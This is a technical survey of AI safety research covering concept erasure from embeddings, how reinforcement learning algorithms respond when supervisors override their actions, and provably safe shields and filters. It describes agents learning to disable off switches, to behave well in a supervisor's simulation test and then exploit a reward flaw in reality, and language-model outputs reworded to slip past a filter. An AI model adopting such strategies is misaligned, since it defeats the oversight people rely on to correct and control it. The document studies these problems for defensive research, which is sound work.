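Two groups can have the same average embedding and still be distinguishable. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independent of the other, and the attribute is their product. One group has the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the other has $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so LEACE changes nothing, and multiplying the two coordinates still gives the attribute every time.

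Even a linear score can separate these groups once a lender applies a threshold. The sum of the coordinates averages zero in both groups, but accepting everyone with a sum above 1 would admit half of the first group and none of the second. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses, not the share of people who pass a cutoff.

Real embeddings show a similar gap between linear and nonlinear probes. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to 49.3 percent, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on face photographs with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. It measured the chance that a probe ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Linear probes scored exactly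 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs. Neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

### When the next stage adapts

The LEACE researchers also erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies, which a linear classifier used to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men and women, then combined these gaps into one number. Erasure cut the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose to 0.158.

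This doesn't violate the guarantee, even though the retrained classifier was still linear, because the guarantee covers everyone in the data together. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a probe might still recover gender among nurses alone.

He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for linear predictors when the task and the attribute are associated. If an eraser equalizes the groups' averages overall and keeps a linear signal for the task, some linear information about the attribute must remain among people with the same task label. Their main example is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, because the tube reveals past treatment.

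In their data, 88 percent of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. Suppose a linear score is $d$ points higher for a collapsed lung, with or without a tube. Patients with tubes would then average $0.77d$ higher than the others, so equalizing the averages means lowering all their scores by $0.77d$. A patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube then scores only $0.23d$ above a patient with neither, which makes the condition harder to detect. The tube can also still be detected from the score, because patients with the same diagnosis differ by $0.77d$ depending on whether they have one.

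Both effects appeared in the experiment. LEACE reduced a linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attack still detected tubes with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870. A modified version that equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis left tubes about as detectable, at 0.767, but kept the score for collapsed lungs at 0.865. Another published defense subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes. Within each diagnosis, it made tubes easier for a neural network to detect than they were in the original embeddings.

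### Erasing against every predictor

Some researchers try to make the embedding independent of the attribute, which would stop even nonlinear probes from recovering it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a measure of dependence that is zero only when the embedding and the attribute are independent. It brought the probes close to chance but usually reduced performance on the main task somewhat. The reduction was smaller for embeddings from more capable language models, which suggests that it comes partly from how a model stores the attribute and not only from a real link between, say, gender and profession.

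Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of other information. They train one network to produce an embedding without the attribute, and a second to rebuild the original from that embedding plus the attribute. If the second network can rebuild the original, the first has discarded nothing else. On the BERT biographies, with gender probes near chance, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, while versions of Obliviator kept it at 56 to 61 percent.

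Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect, the new embedding is fully independent of the attribute, and everything else in the original embedding is independent of it too. The last condition rarely holds for gender and profession. The LEACE researchers conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

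Stronger erasure can make an attribute easier to learn. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) erased the class labels from image data sets and then trained new networks to predict those labels. LEACE, which equalizes the classes' averages, slowed learning in every type of network they tried. They also tested a stronger eraser that equalizes the classes' variances and covariances too. With this eraser, some advanced networks suddenly improved after about 16 passes through the data and reached a lower loss than networks trained on the original images. The eraser had edited each class differently, and the networks learned to recognize the edits.

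### Where linear erasure is enough

A linear guarantee can be enough if the next stage is linear and will stay fixed. For example, an insurer whose price is a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates would charge men and women the same average price after LEACE, at least on the data used to fit the eraser. The profession classifier's gap was also smallest when nobody retrained it. If outsiders can train their own models on the embeddings, He and colleagues recommend nonlinear erasure designed for the task, or controls such as access restrictions and data use agreements.

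Erasure can also test what a model relies on. The LEACE paper erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. It worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser to embeddings that the earlier ones had already changed. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model was relying on part-of-speech information.

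This test depends on the eraser removing little besides the attribute. A cruder eraser raised the error to 3.24, which would have made the model seem to rely on the attribute far more than it does. A drop in performance is also more informative than no drop, because a model that does just as well after linear erasure may still be using a nonlinear trace of the attribute.

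## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are overridden

When a safety layer overrides the actions of a policy that is still training, it also changes the experience the policy learns from.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrated the problem with a warehouse robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximizes its reward will stay indoors, even though its designers still want it to fetch boxes.

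Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the one that would be best without interruptions, however often people interrupt it. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, another common algorithm, does not. Langlois and Everitt later extended the analysis to many more kinds of override.

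### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt start from an ordinary Markov decision process and add a function that gives the action actually executed. Their modified-action Markov decision process is

$$
\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},P_S,P_A,R,\gamma),
$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the states and actions, $P_S$ gives the probability of each next state, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new part, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, is the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. Without a safety layer, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\pi(a\mid s)$. If the warehouse robot always chooses to carry boxes when it is outside, $P_A$ gives carrying a probability of 0.5 and shutting down a probability of 0.5.

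Action masking is another choice of $P_A$. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, not only on what it does in the current state. The model therefore covers a supervisor who tests a policy in simulation before letting it act, or who examines a network's internal activations and lets it proceed only if they look acceptable. Some modifications are accidents, such as a worn motor or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheaper hardware.

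### Two ways to avoid an override

A policy can get more reward by reaching states where the override restricts it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm has an "adversarial state incentive" if it prefers policies that do this.

A policy can also avoid triggering the override in the current step, either by choosing an action that the rule doesn't catch or by developing internal workings that look harmless to someone inspecting them. An algorithm that favors such policies has an "adversarial policy incentive". Both terms describe which policies training favors, so they apply even to a simple program with no concept of a supervisor.

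The formal definitions use a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The override affects reward directly, by changing the executed action, and indirectly, by changing which policy the algorithm learns. A policy incentive is possible if the two routes meet at the current action. A state incentive is possible if the indirect route passes through a state before meeting the direct one. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram to make clear that a single decision can't depend on the result of the override that follows it.

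An algorithm that would learn the same policy whatever the override did has neither incentive.

### Why the next action matters

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table. Each entry, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from executing action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. The policy usually picks the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward a target:

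$$
Q(S_t,A_t)\leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t)+\alpha\,\bigl[\text{target}-Q(S_t,A_t)\bigr].
$$

The learning target is the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next, which depends on what the next action is assumed to be. Sarsa normally uses the action that the policy takes next. When actions can be overridden, that could be either the action the policy proposes or the one that takes place, so Langlois and Everitt define a "virtual" version of Sarsa that uses the former and an "empirical" version that uses the latter.

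| Algorithm | Target | Next action in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $R_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(S_{t+1},a')$ | The one with the highest entry |
| Virtual Sarsa | $R_t+\gamma\,Q(S_{t+1},A')$, with $A'$ drawn from $\pi$ | One the policy proposes |
| Empirical Sarsa | $R_t+\gamma\,Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})$, with $A_{t+1}$ drawn from $P_A$ | The one that takes place |

In the warehouse example, if each trip is a separate episode without discounting, the two table entries for the state where the robot is outside equal the rewards, which are 1 for carrying boxes and 0 for shutting down. Rain doesn't lower the entry for carrying, because on rainy days the robot executes "shut down" and the algorithm updates that entry instead.

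To set the entry for going outside, Q-learning uses the better of the two entries that follow, which is 1. Virtual Sarsa uses the entry for the action the policy proposes, carrying, which is also 1. Both robots go outside, because 1 is more than 0.6, the value of staying indoors. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes place, which is carrying half the time and shutting down the other half. Its entry settles at 0.5, so the robot stays indoors.

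In Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, the override affects how often the algorithm updates each entry but not the value the entry approaches. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to the values that would be correct without the override, provided they try every action in every state often enough. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls this kind of result "effective disbelief", meaning that an agent behaves as if some event could never happen.

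Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it has a state incentive but no policy incentive. The value of going outside includes the chance of a later shutdown. But the policy chooses its current action by comparing the values of executing each action, not of proposing it, so it will keep proposing the highest-valued action even if a supervisor always blocks it.

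Evolution strategies, which don't use a table like this, try many variations of a policy, measure the total reward each one earns, and shift toward those that earned more. The total reflects every override, present or future, so these methods create both incentives. In the warehouse, a policy of going out would average 0.5 and one of staying in would earn 0.6, so the robot would stay in.

Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, one action earns 2 points and another loses 2, and both end the episode. A third earns 1 point and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9. A supervisor replaces the third action with the losing one, but only if the policy is certain to choose the third. If the policy always takes the 2 points, the third action is worth $1+0.9\times2=2.8$, so the policy should switch to it. Once the policy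 always chooses the third action, the supervisor intervenes and that action's value falls to $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$, so the policy should switch back. Langlois and Everitt prove that the algorithm converges when a consistent solution exists, but they don't say in general when one does.

### Testing a policy in simulation

Langlois and Everitt designed a small environment in which the four algorithms don't all behave alike. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. With a probability of 10 percent it ends up in the place it did not choose, which ensures that it experiences both. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward:

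| Place | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The supervisor doesn't check what the agent is about to do in reality.

Each algorithm was trained 100 times, and all runs of the same algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules and exclude random exploration.

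| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value choosing reality at $0.9\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$ and choosing simulation at $0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2$. They choose reality, the supervisor catches them, and they lose 3 points nearly every time. The loss never changes the policy, because both algorithms record it under "abort" rather than under the choice of reality.

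Empirical Sarsa includes the forced abort in its estimate of future reward. It values reality at $0.9\times(-3)+0.1\times1=-2.6$ and simulation at 0.6, so it chooses simulation, where there is no supervisor. It could do better by completing the task in simulation, which would get it past the supervisor's check. But the table gives 1 for exploiting the simulation and 0 for completing the task there, and neither number accounts for what the supervisor would then allow in reality.

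The evolution strategy found the policy that earns the most reward. This policy behaves well in simulation, which loses it a point in the one in ten episodes that take place there, and exploits the flaw in reality. A policy that chose reality and completed the task in both places without exploiting the flaw would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt compare this behavior to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates during testing so that it can act differently when the stakes are higher.

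"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" describes Q-learning and virtual Sarsa as arguably the best of the four algorithms for safety, even though they earn the least reward, because their constant attempts to exploit the flaw make the faulty reward obvious. This argument depends on somebody looking at the attempts, since a developer who sees only executed actions would see an agent that keeps aborting. It also depends on the override continuing to work, because a policy that has learned to ignore the supervisor will exploit the flaw as soon as the supervisor is gone.

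### The off switch and the whisky

Two other environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small grid worlds for testing safety. In both, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and episodes last at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch environment, the agent must pass through a cell where there is a 50 percent chance that an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the button route takes 15, the direct route earns 40 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average of −30. The button route always earns 35, so an agent that takes interruptions into account has a strong reason to disable them.

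In the whisky environment, a flask on the way to the goal gives 5 extra points. After drinking it, the agent acts at random most of the time and struggles to reach the goal. The designers want the agent to account for this effect on its later actions and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt used slightly altered versions of both. They shrank the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the goal, because random moves do less harm on a small grid. The trained policies behaved as follows:

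| Algorithm | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

Each algorithm gets exactly one environment right because its behavior in both depends on whether its estimate of the future includes changes to its own actions. If the estimate leaves them out, the agent has no reason to disable the switch, but it drinks the whisky because it expects to walk straight to the goal afterwards. If the estimate includes them, the agent avoids the whisky but disables the switch. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result was less steady than the table suggests, as individual runs switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably due to a fixed learning rate.

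A designer can handle both cases correctly by choosing which action the algorithm records in each. For the whisky, the algorithm can record the proposed action, so when the drunken agent proposes to go right but stumbles left, it records "right". The estimated value of going right then falls because it includes the results of the stumbles, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the algorithm can keep recording the executed action, so the interruption still doesn't affect what Q-learning learns.

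With the same change, Q-learning would no longer be indifferent to the override in the warehouse. If the algorithm recorded "carry" every time the robot proposed it, including on rainy days, the entry for carrying would fall to 0.5 and the robot would stay indoors. A developer who wants an agent to ignore an override therefore has to check both the algorithm and what goes into the training data.

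This fix works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. In the simulation example, the supervisor reacts to what the policy would do in a different state, so the override can't be treated as an ordinary part of the environment, whichever action is recorded.

Being indifferent to an override is different from respecting it. A Q-learning agent leaves the button alone because pressing it takes extra steps and brings no benefit that the algorithm counts. If the button lay on the shortest route to the goal, the agent would step on it.

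### Correcting the on-policy explanation

Leike and colleagues attributed the split between algorithms to whether they learn "on-policy" or "off-policy". An on-policy algorithm estimates the value of the policy that produces its data, while an off-policy algorithm like Q-learning can estimate the value of a different policy, such as the one it would follow if nobody interfered. Orseau and Armstrong had relied on the same distinction in their proof about Q-learning.

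Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict how it responds to overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but converges to the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are both on-policy, but one avoids the supervisor and the other deceives it. The response depends on which next action the algorithm uses in its learning target, or whether it uses a target at all.

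Orseau and Armstrong's own paper contained a counterexample. They had repaired Sarsa by making each update use an action drawn from its uninterrupted policy, a rule that Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa.

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption temporarily hands control to a fixed alternative policy, while Langlois and Everitt allow overrides that depend on the learned policy, as in the simulated test. But Orseau and Armstrong also considered environments in which the current state doesn't capture everything relevant from the past. They proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to groups of agents that learn together.

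### Conditions that real systems may not meet

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A veto that always works makes this impossible, because the agent never executes the forbidden action and so never updates that action's entry in the value table. Suppose the best permitted action is worth 5. If the forbidden action's entry starts at 0, the agent will settle on the permitted action and seem to have learned the rule, even though it has learned nothing about the forbidden action. If the entry starts at 10, the agent will propose the forbidden action forever.

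Orseau and Armstrong dealt with this by letting some interruptions fail. The probability that an interruption succeeds rises toward 1 but stays below it, slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. A failed interruption may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for one at the edge of a cliff. Random exploration played the same role in the simulation example. The table-based agents tried a random action 10 percent of the time, so in about 7 percent of the supervisor's checks they did something other than exploit. This let them act in reality often enough to learn that exploiting earned 3.

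The proofs also describe only the end result of training. In the simulation example, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa first chose reality and completed the task, for a reward close to 2, only because of how they broke ties between equal entries. They learned to exploit the flaw later. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data than the others to find its deceptive policy, so any of the four could have looked honest after a short training run.

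All of these policies were tables with a separate entry for each state and action. In a neural network, an update for one situation also changes the estimates for others, which the proofs don't cover. Small changes to an algorithm can also matter. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning that often adds up the rewards from several real steps before using its estimate of future rewards. They report that with three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those steps include the agent's drunken moves, so the algorithm takes their effects into account, much as empirical Sarsa does. They therefore used one step in their experiments.

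Overrides can also cause problems for policies with memory, even when the policies are no longer learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action model to simulated drones that see only part of the traffic around them and use memory to keep track of the rest. While a pilot or safety system is in control, the memory keeps updating with observations from maneuvers the policy did not choose. After the policy regained control, it had a higher risk of collision. Three redesigned networks receive information about the interruption, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74 percent without doing worse on uninterrupted flights.

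### Policy gradients and language models

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues classed both policy gradients and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though they thought a simple modification might sometimes fix this.

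Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in a single experiment. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override favored actions to which the policy gave low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action, which made the override usually choose a better one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals about evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of all. It neither ignored the override, as Q-learning and Sarsa did, nor learned to use it, as the evolution strategy did. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation of its behavior to future work.

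Robotics researchers have since developed the theory further, mainly on how the update should treat a step on which the safety layer replaced the action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot starts to lose its balance. The update is biased if it treats the controller's actions as the policy's own. The paper proves that the bias disappears if the update skips the steps on which the controller acted but still counts the rewards that came later. On a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery controller often failed, the full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while a version that didn't skip those steps reached it in two.

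Skipping the overridden steps does not make the policy ignore the override, because the corrected update improves the return that the policy and the controller earn together. In the warehouse, the update would skip the step on which the person shuts the robot down, but the earlier decision to go outside would still receive the zero that followed. Going out would average 0.5, and the robot would learn to stay in. Daneshmand and colleagues intend to leave the recovery controller on after training, so the combined return is the right quantity to improve for their robots, but with an off switch, improving it would reward disabling the switch.

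That proof assumes that the override depends only on the state, so the policy can't prevent it by proposing a different action in that state. Many safety layers instead react to the proposed action. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) proves that the update is then unbiased if it assigns the return to the proposed action and the correction rule doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The policy can then learn to avoid proposals that trigger corrections that lower the return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows that, under action projection, a related method's update is generally biased if the calculation omits the projection.

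Developers can treat such a projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that under mild assumptions the best achievable values are the same either way, though learning can differ in practice. They leave PPO out of their theory because its extra modifications would need much longer derivations.

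These results suggest that a policy-gradient method with a correct update will take overrides into account, as evolution strategies do, rather than ignore them, as Q-learning does. But the proofs don't cover a supervisor who reacts to the policy as a whole. In the simulation example, the policy's behavior in simulation determines what the supervisor allows in reality, but the simulated action is not a step in the real episode, so the update cannot assign credit to it. If the simulation and the real task were parts of one training episode, the same method could learn to behave well in the simulation in order to exploit the real task.

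It is unsettled whether language models learn to avoid overrides in these ways. The experiments above used small tables and simulated robots. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted language models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, but they measured the accuracy of the answers. Performance fell by up to 60 percent when new information arrived late in a model's reasoning. This finding doesn't settle the question, because a model can handle interruptions badly without having any incentive to prevent them.

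The theory gives a prediction for a simple case. Suppose a language model can give an honest answer that earns a reward of 0.6, a false but flattering answer that earns 1, or a reworded version of the false answer that earns 0.9. During training, a filter always replaces the original false answer with a refusal that earns 0, but misses the reworded version. If developers assign the 0 to the answer the model proposed, training makes the original false answer less likely and favors the reworded one. If they drop blocked answers from the training data, the model may keep proposing the original false answer, but the reworded one still earns more than the honest one.

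## Shields and safety filters that work, and their conditions

A safety layer is much harder to get around when its designers can define the bad outcome itself and predict which actions could lead to it. A rule against hitting a wall covers every route into the wall, including routes nobody listed, while a filter that recognizes one wording of a false answer can miss another. Shields and safety filters use rules that define the bad outcome, and under the right conditions they come with a proof that the system will never break those rules.

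### Building a shield from a rule and a model

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-liter hot-water tank. A policy opens and closes the inflow valve and learns by trial and error to use the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out.

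To build the shield, the designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment or at the next step. They also write a simplified model of the tank. The model can leave out the heater, which doesn't affect the rule, but it must allow every way the real water level might change.

Software then turns the rule and the model into a game. Each second, an imaginary opponent picks any inflow and outflow that the model allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The software discards every state that breaks the rule. It then discards every state from which the opponent can force the game into a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. From any state that remains, the controller can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states. The game for the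 tank has 602 states.

The finished shield enforces limits that nobody wrote into the rule. It forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because opening it at 94 could add 6 liters before the valve can close again, which would fill the tank. Closing the valve at 3 liters could drain the tank before it can reopen, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. A check that covered only the next second would allow opening the valve at 97 liters, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close.

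Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the policy did next. The guarantee no longer holds if the real tank leaks or otherwise behaves in a way the model excludes.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the policy a list of safe actions, and post-posed if it corrects an unsafe choice. Preemptive shielding needs a learning algorithm that can handle a list that changes from step to step. Post-posed shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, because the policy doesn't need any information about the shield. But if the policy is still learning, the designers have to decide what to record when it proposes one action and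 the shield executes another. They can penalize the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward that the executed action earned.

Suppose a robot at the edge of a cliff gets 5 points for turning left and 3 for turning right. Going forward would take it off the cliff, so the shield replaces "forward" with "left". If the algorithm credits "forward" with what followed, its estimated value also becomes 5, because proposing it has the same result as proposing "left". A policy that breaks ties at random will then propose "forward" half the time, and more training won't change this. A 1-point punishment for proposing "forward" would lower its value to 4 and break the tie. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even punishment doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on with or without it.

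Penalizing the policy for unsafe actions can also make it perform worse. In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The only version that found the best path used no penalties and had the policy rank three actions, from which the shield executed the first safe one. The versions with penalties settled on worse paths. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine may surface, and the policy learned to play as well as it did without the shield.

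Many environments involve chance and may offer no completely safe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that handles this by calculating each action's risk, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the policy takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies. In a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, policies trained with thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent had few accidents, while a policy without a shield kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

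Such a threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole episode. A policy that takes 50 actions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of slipping into the lava, has about a 40 percent chance of ending up there.

The model of the environment is usually the hardest part to supply. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates it automatically for their own grid worlds, but they call building accurate models of other environments "a formidable challenge". Their method must also list every state, which limits it to small problems.

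### A filter that costs no performance

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so control engineers usually use safety filters defined directly on them. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that an ideal filter does not make the policy perform worse, contrary to what many researchers have assumed about filters.

Shields and safety filters start with a set of failure states that must never occur, such as a collision. The safe set, written $\Omega^*$, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. Suppose a car that can't steer is heading for a wall at 20 meters per second and can slow down by 8 meters per second each second. It needs 25 meters to stop, so if the wall is 20 meters away, the car is already outside the safe set even though it hasn't failed yet.

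In a state $s$ inside the safe set, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the safe set:

$$
\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\text{every possible next state is in }\Omega^*\}.
$$

A perfect filter $\phi$ takes the state $s$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns the action to execute. The returned action $\phi(s,a)$ is always safe, and it is the same as $a$ whenever $a$ is already safe. In the example, the filter brakes only at the last moment when braking still works.

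The policy then trains in a filtered environment, where proposing $a$ has the same results as executing $\phi(s,a)$. This is a special case of the modified-action model, in which the override depends only on the state and the proposal. The theorem says that if every episode starts in the safe set and the same filter runs in training and deployment, then:

- No failure ever occurs, whatever the policy proposes.
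- Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails, provided it acts through the filter.

The system can never reach a failure state because it starts in the safe set and every executed action keeps it there. Convergence follows because the filter doesn't change over time. Proposing a given action in a given state therefore always leads to each result with the same probability, so the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, and existing convergence proofs apply to it.

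To show that the filter costs no performance, the proof compares two equations for the best achievable return $V^*(s)$. In the filtered environment, the policy chooses among all proposals. A policy that must be safe by itself chooses among safe actions only. The two maximums are equal:

$$
\max_{a}\bigl[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s')\bigr]
=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s')\bigr].
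$$

$s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action on the left, and the state that follows $a$ itself on the right. The left side can't be larger, because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and it can't be smaller, because the policy can get any safe action by proposing it. Since the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, each equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both cases.

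Suppose two safe actions give rewards of 5 and 3, and an unsafe one would give 10. The filter replaces the unsafe action with one of the safe ones, so a policy can get at most 5, the same as if it could choose only safe actions. A stricter filter that also blocked the action with reward 5 would still be safe, but the highest possible reward would fall to 3.

The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that have no chance of failure, so it doesn't guarantee the 10 points. A policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could earn more.

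### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the Goal task, a small car drives to a target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, the car follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The car's sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second.

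Nobody can compute a perfect filter for systems this large, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy to keep the car safe, along with a network that estimates whether a state is safe. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter overrides the proposed action if the network rates it unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can stop safely.

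Policies trained for 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task, and each run was repeated five times. No run with the rollout-based filter had a violation on either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because its network made errors, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods without a filter. One ended the episode after each violation, and the other, constrained policy optimization, put a budget on violations.

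Policies trained under the filters matched or exceeded the returns of both unfiltered methods. On Circle, the rollout-based filter gave a significantly higher return than any other method, and the policy learned faster. Oh and colleagues think this is because driving fast near the wall often leads to crashes, so with the filter the policy lost less training time to crashes.

The theorem predicts the safety result because stopping is known to be safe for this car. It doesn't cover the performance result, since the rollout-based filter may reject a safe action if the fallback policy isn't good enough to keep the system safe afterward. The results suggest that such errors had little effect on performance in these two tasks. The count of zero covers only the training of the driving policy, not the 2 million simulated steps the researchers had already used to train the fallback policy.

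### Where the assumptions can break

A real system can violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- The safe set may be empty. If a gust of wind could be arbitrarily strong, even with a tiny probability, a drone has no state from which it is certain to stay safe. Designers then have to assume a maximum gust, and the guarantee holds only up to that limit.
- The filter may be impossible to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method works for at most six continuous state variables.
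- The environment may change. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, so a filter computed for new brakes will act too late.
- The system may start outside the safe set, for example when a person switches on a driving aid just before a collision.
- The state may not be fully visible. A filter can't calculate the distance to a pedestrian hidden behind a truck.
- Learning may not converge, because real training often doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence proofs.

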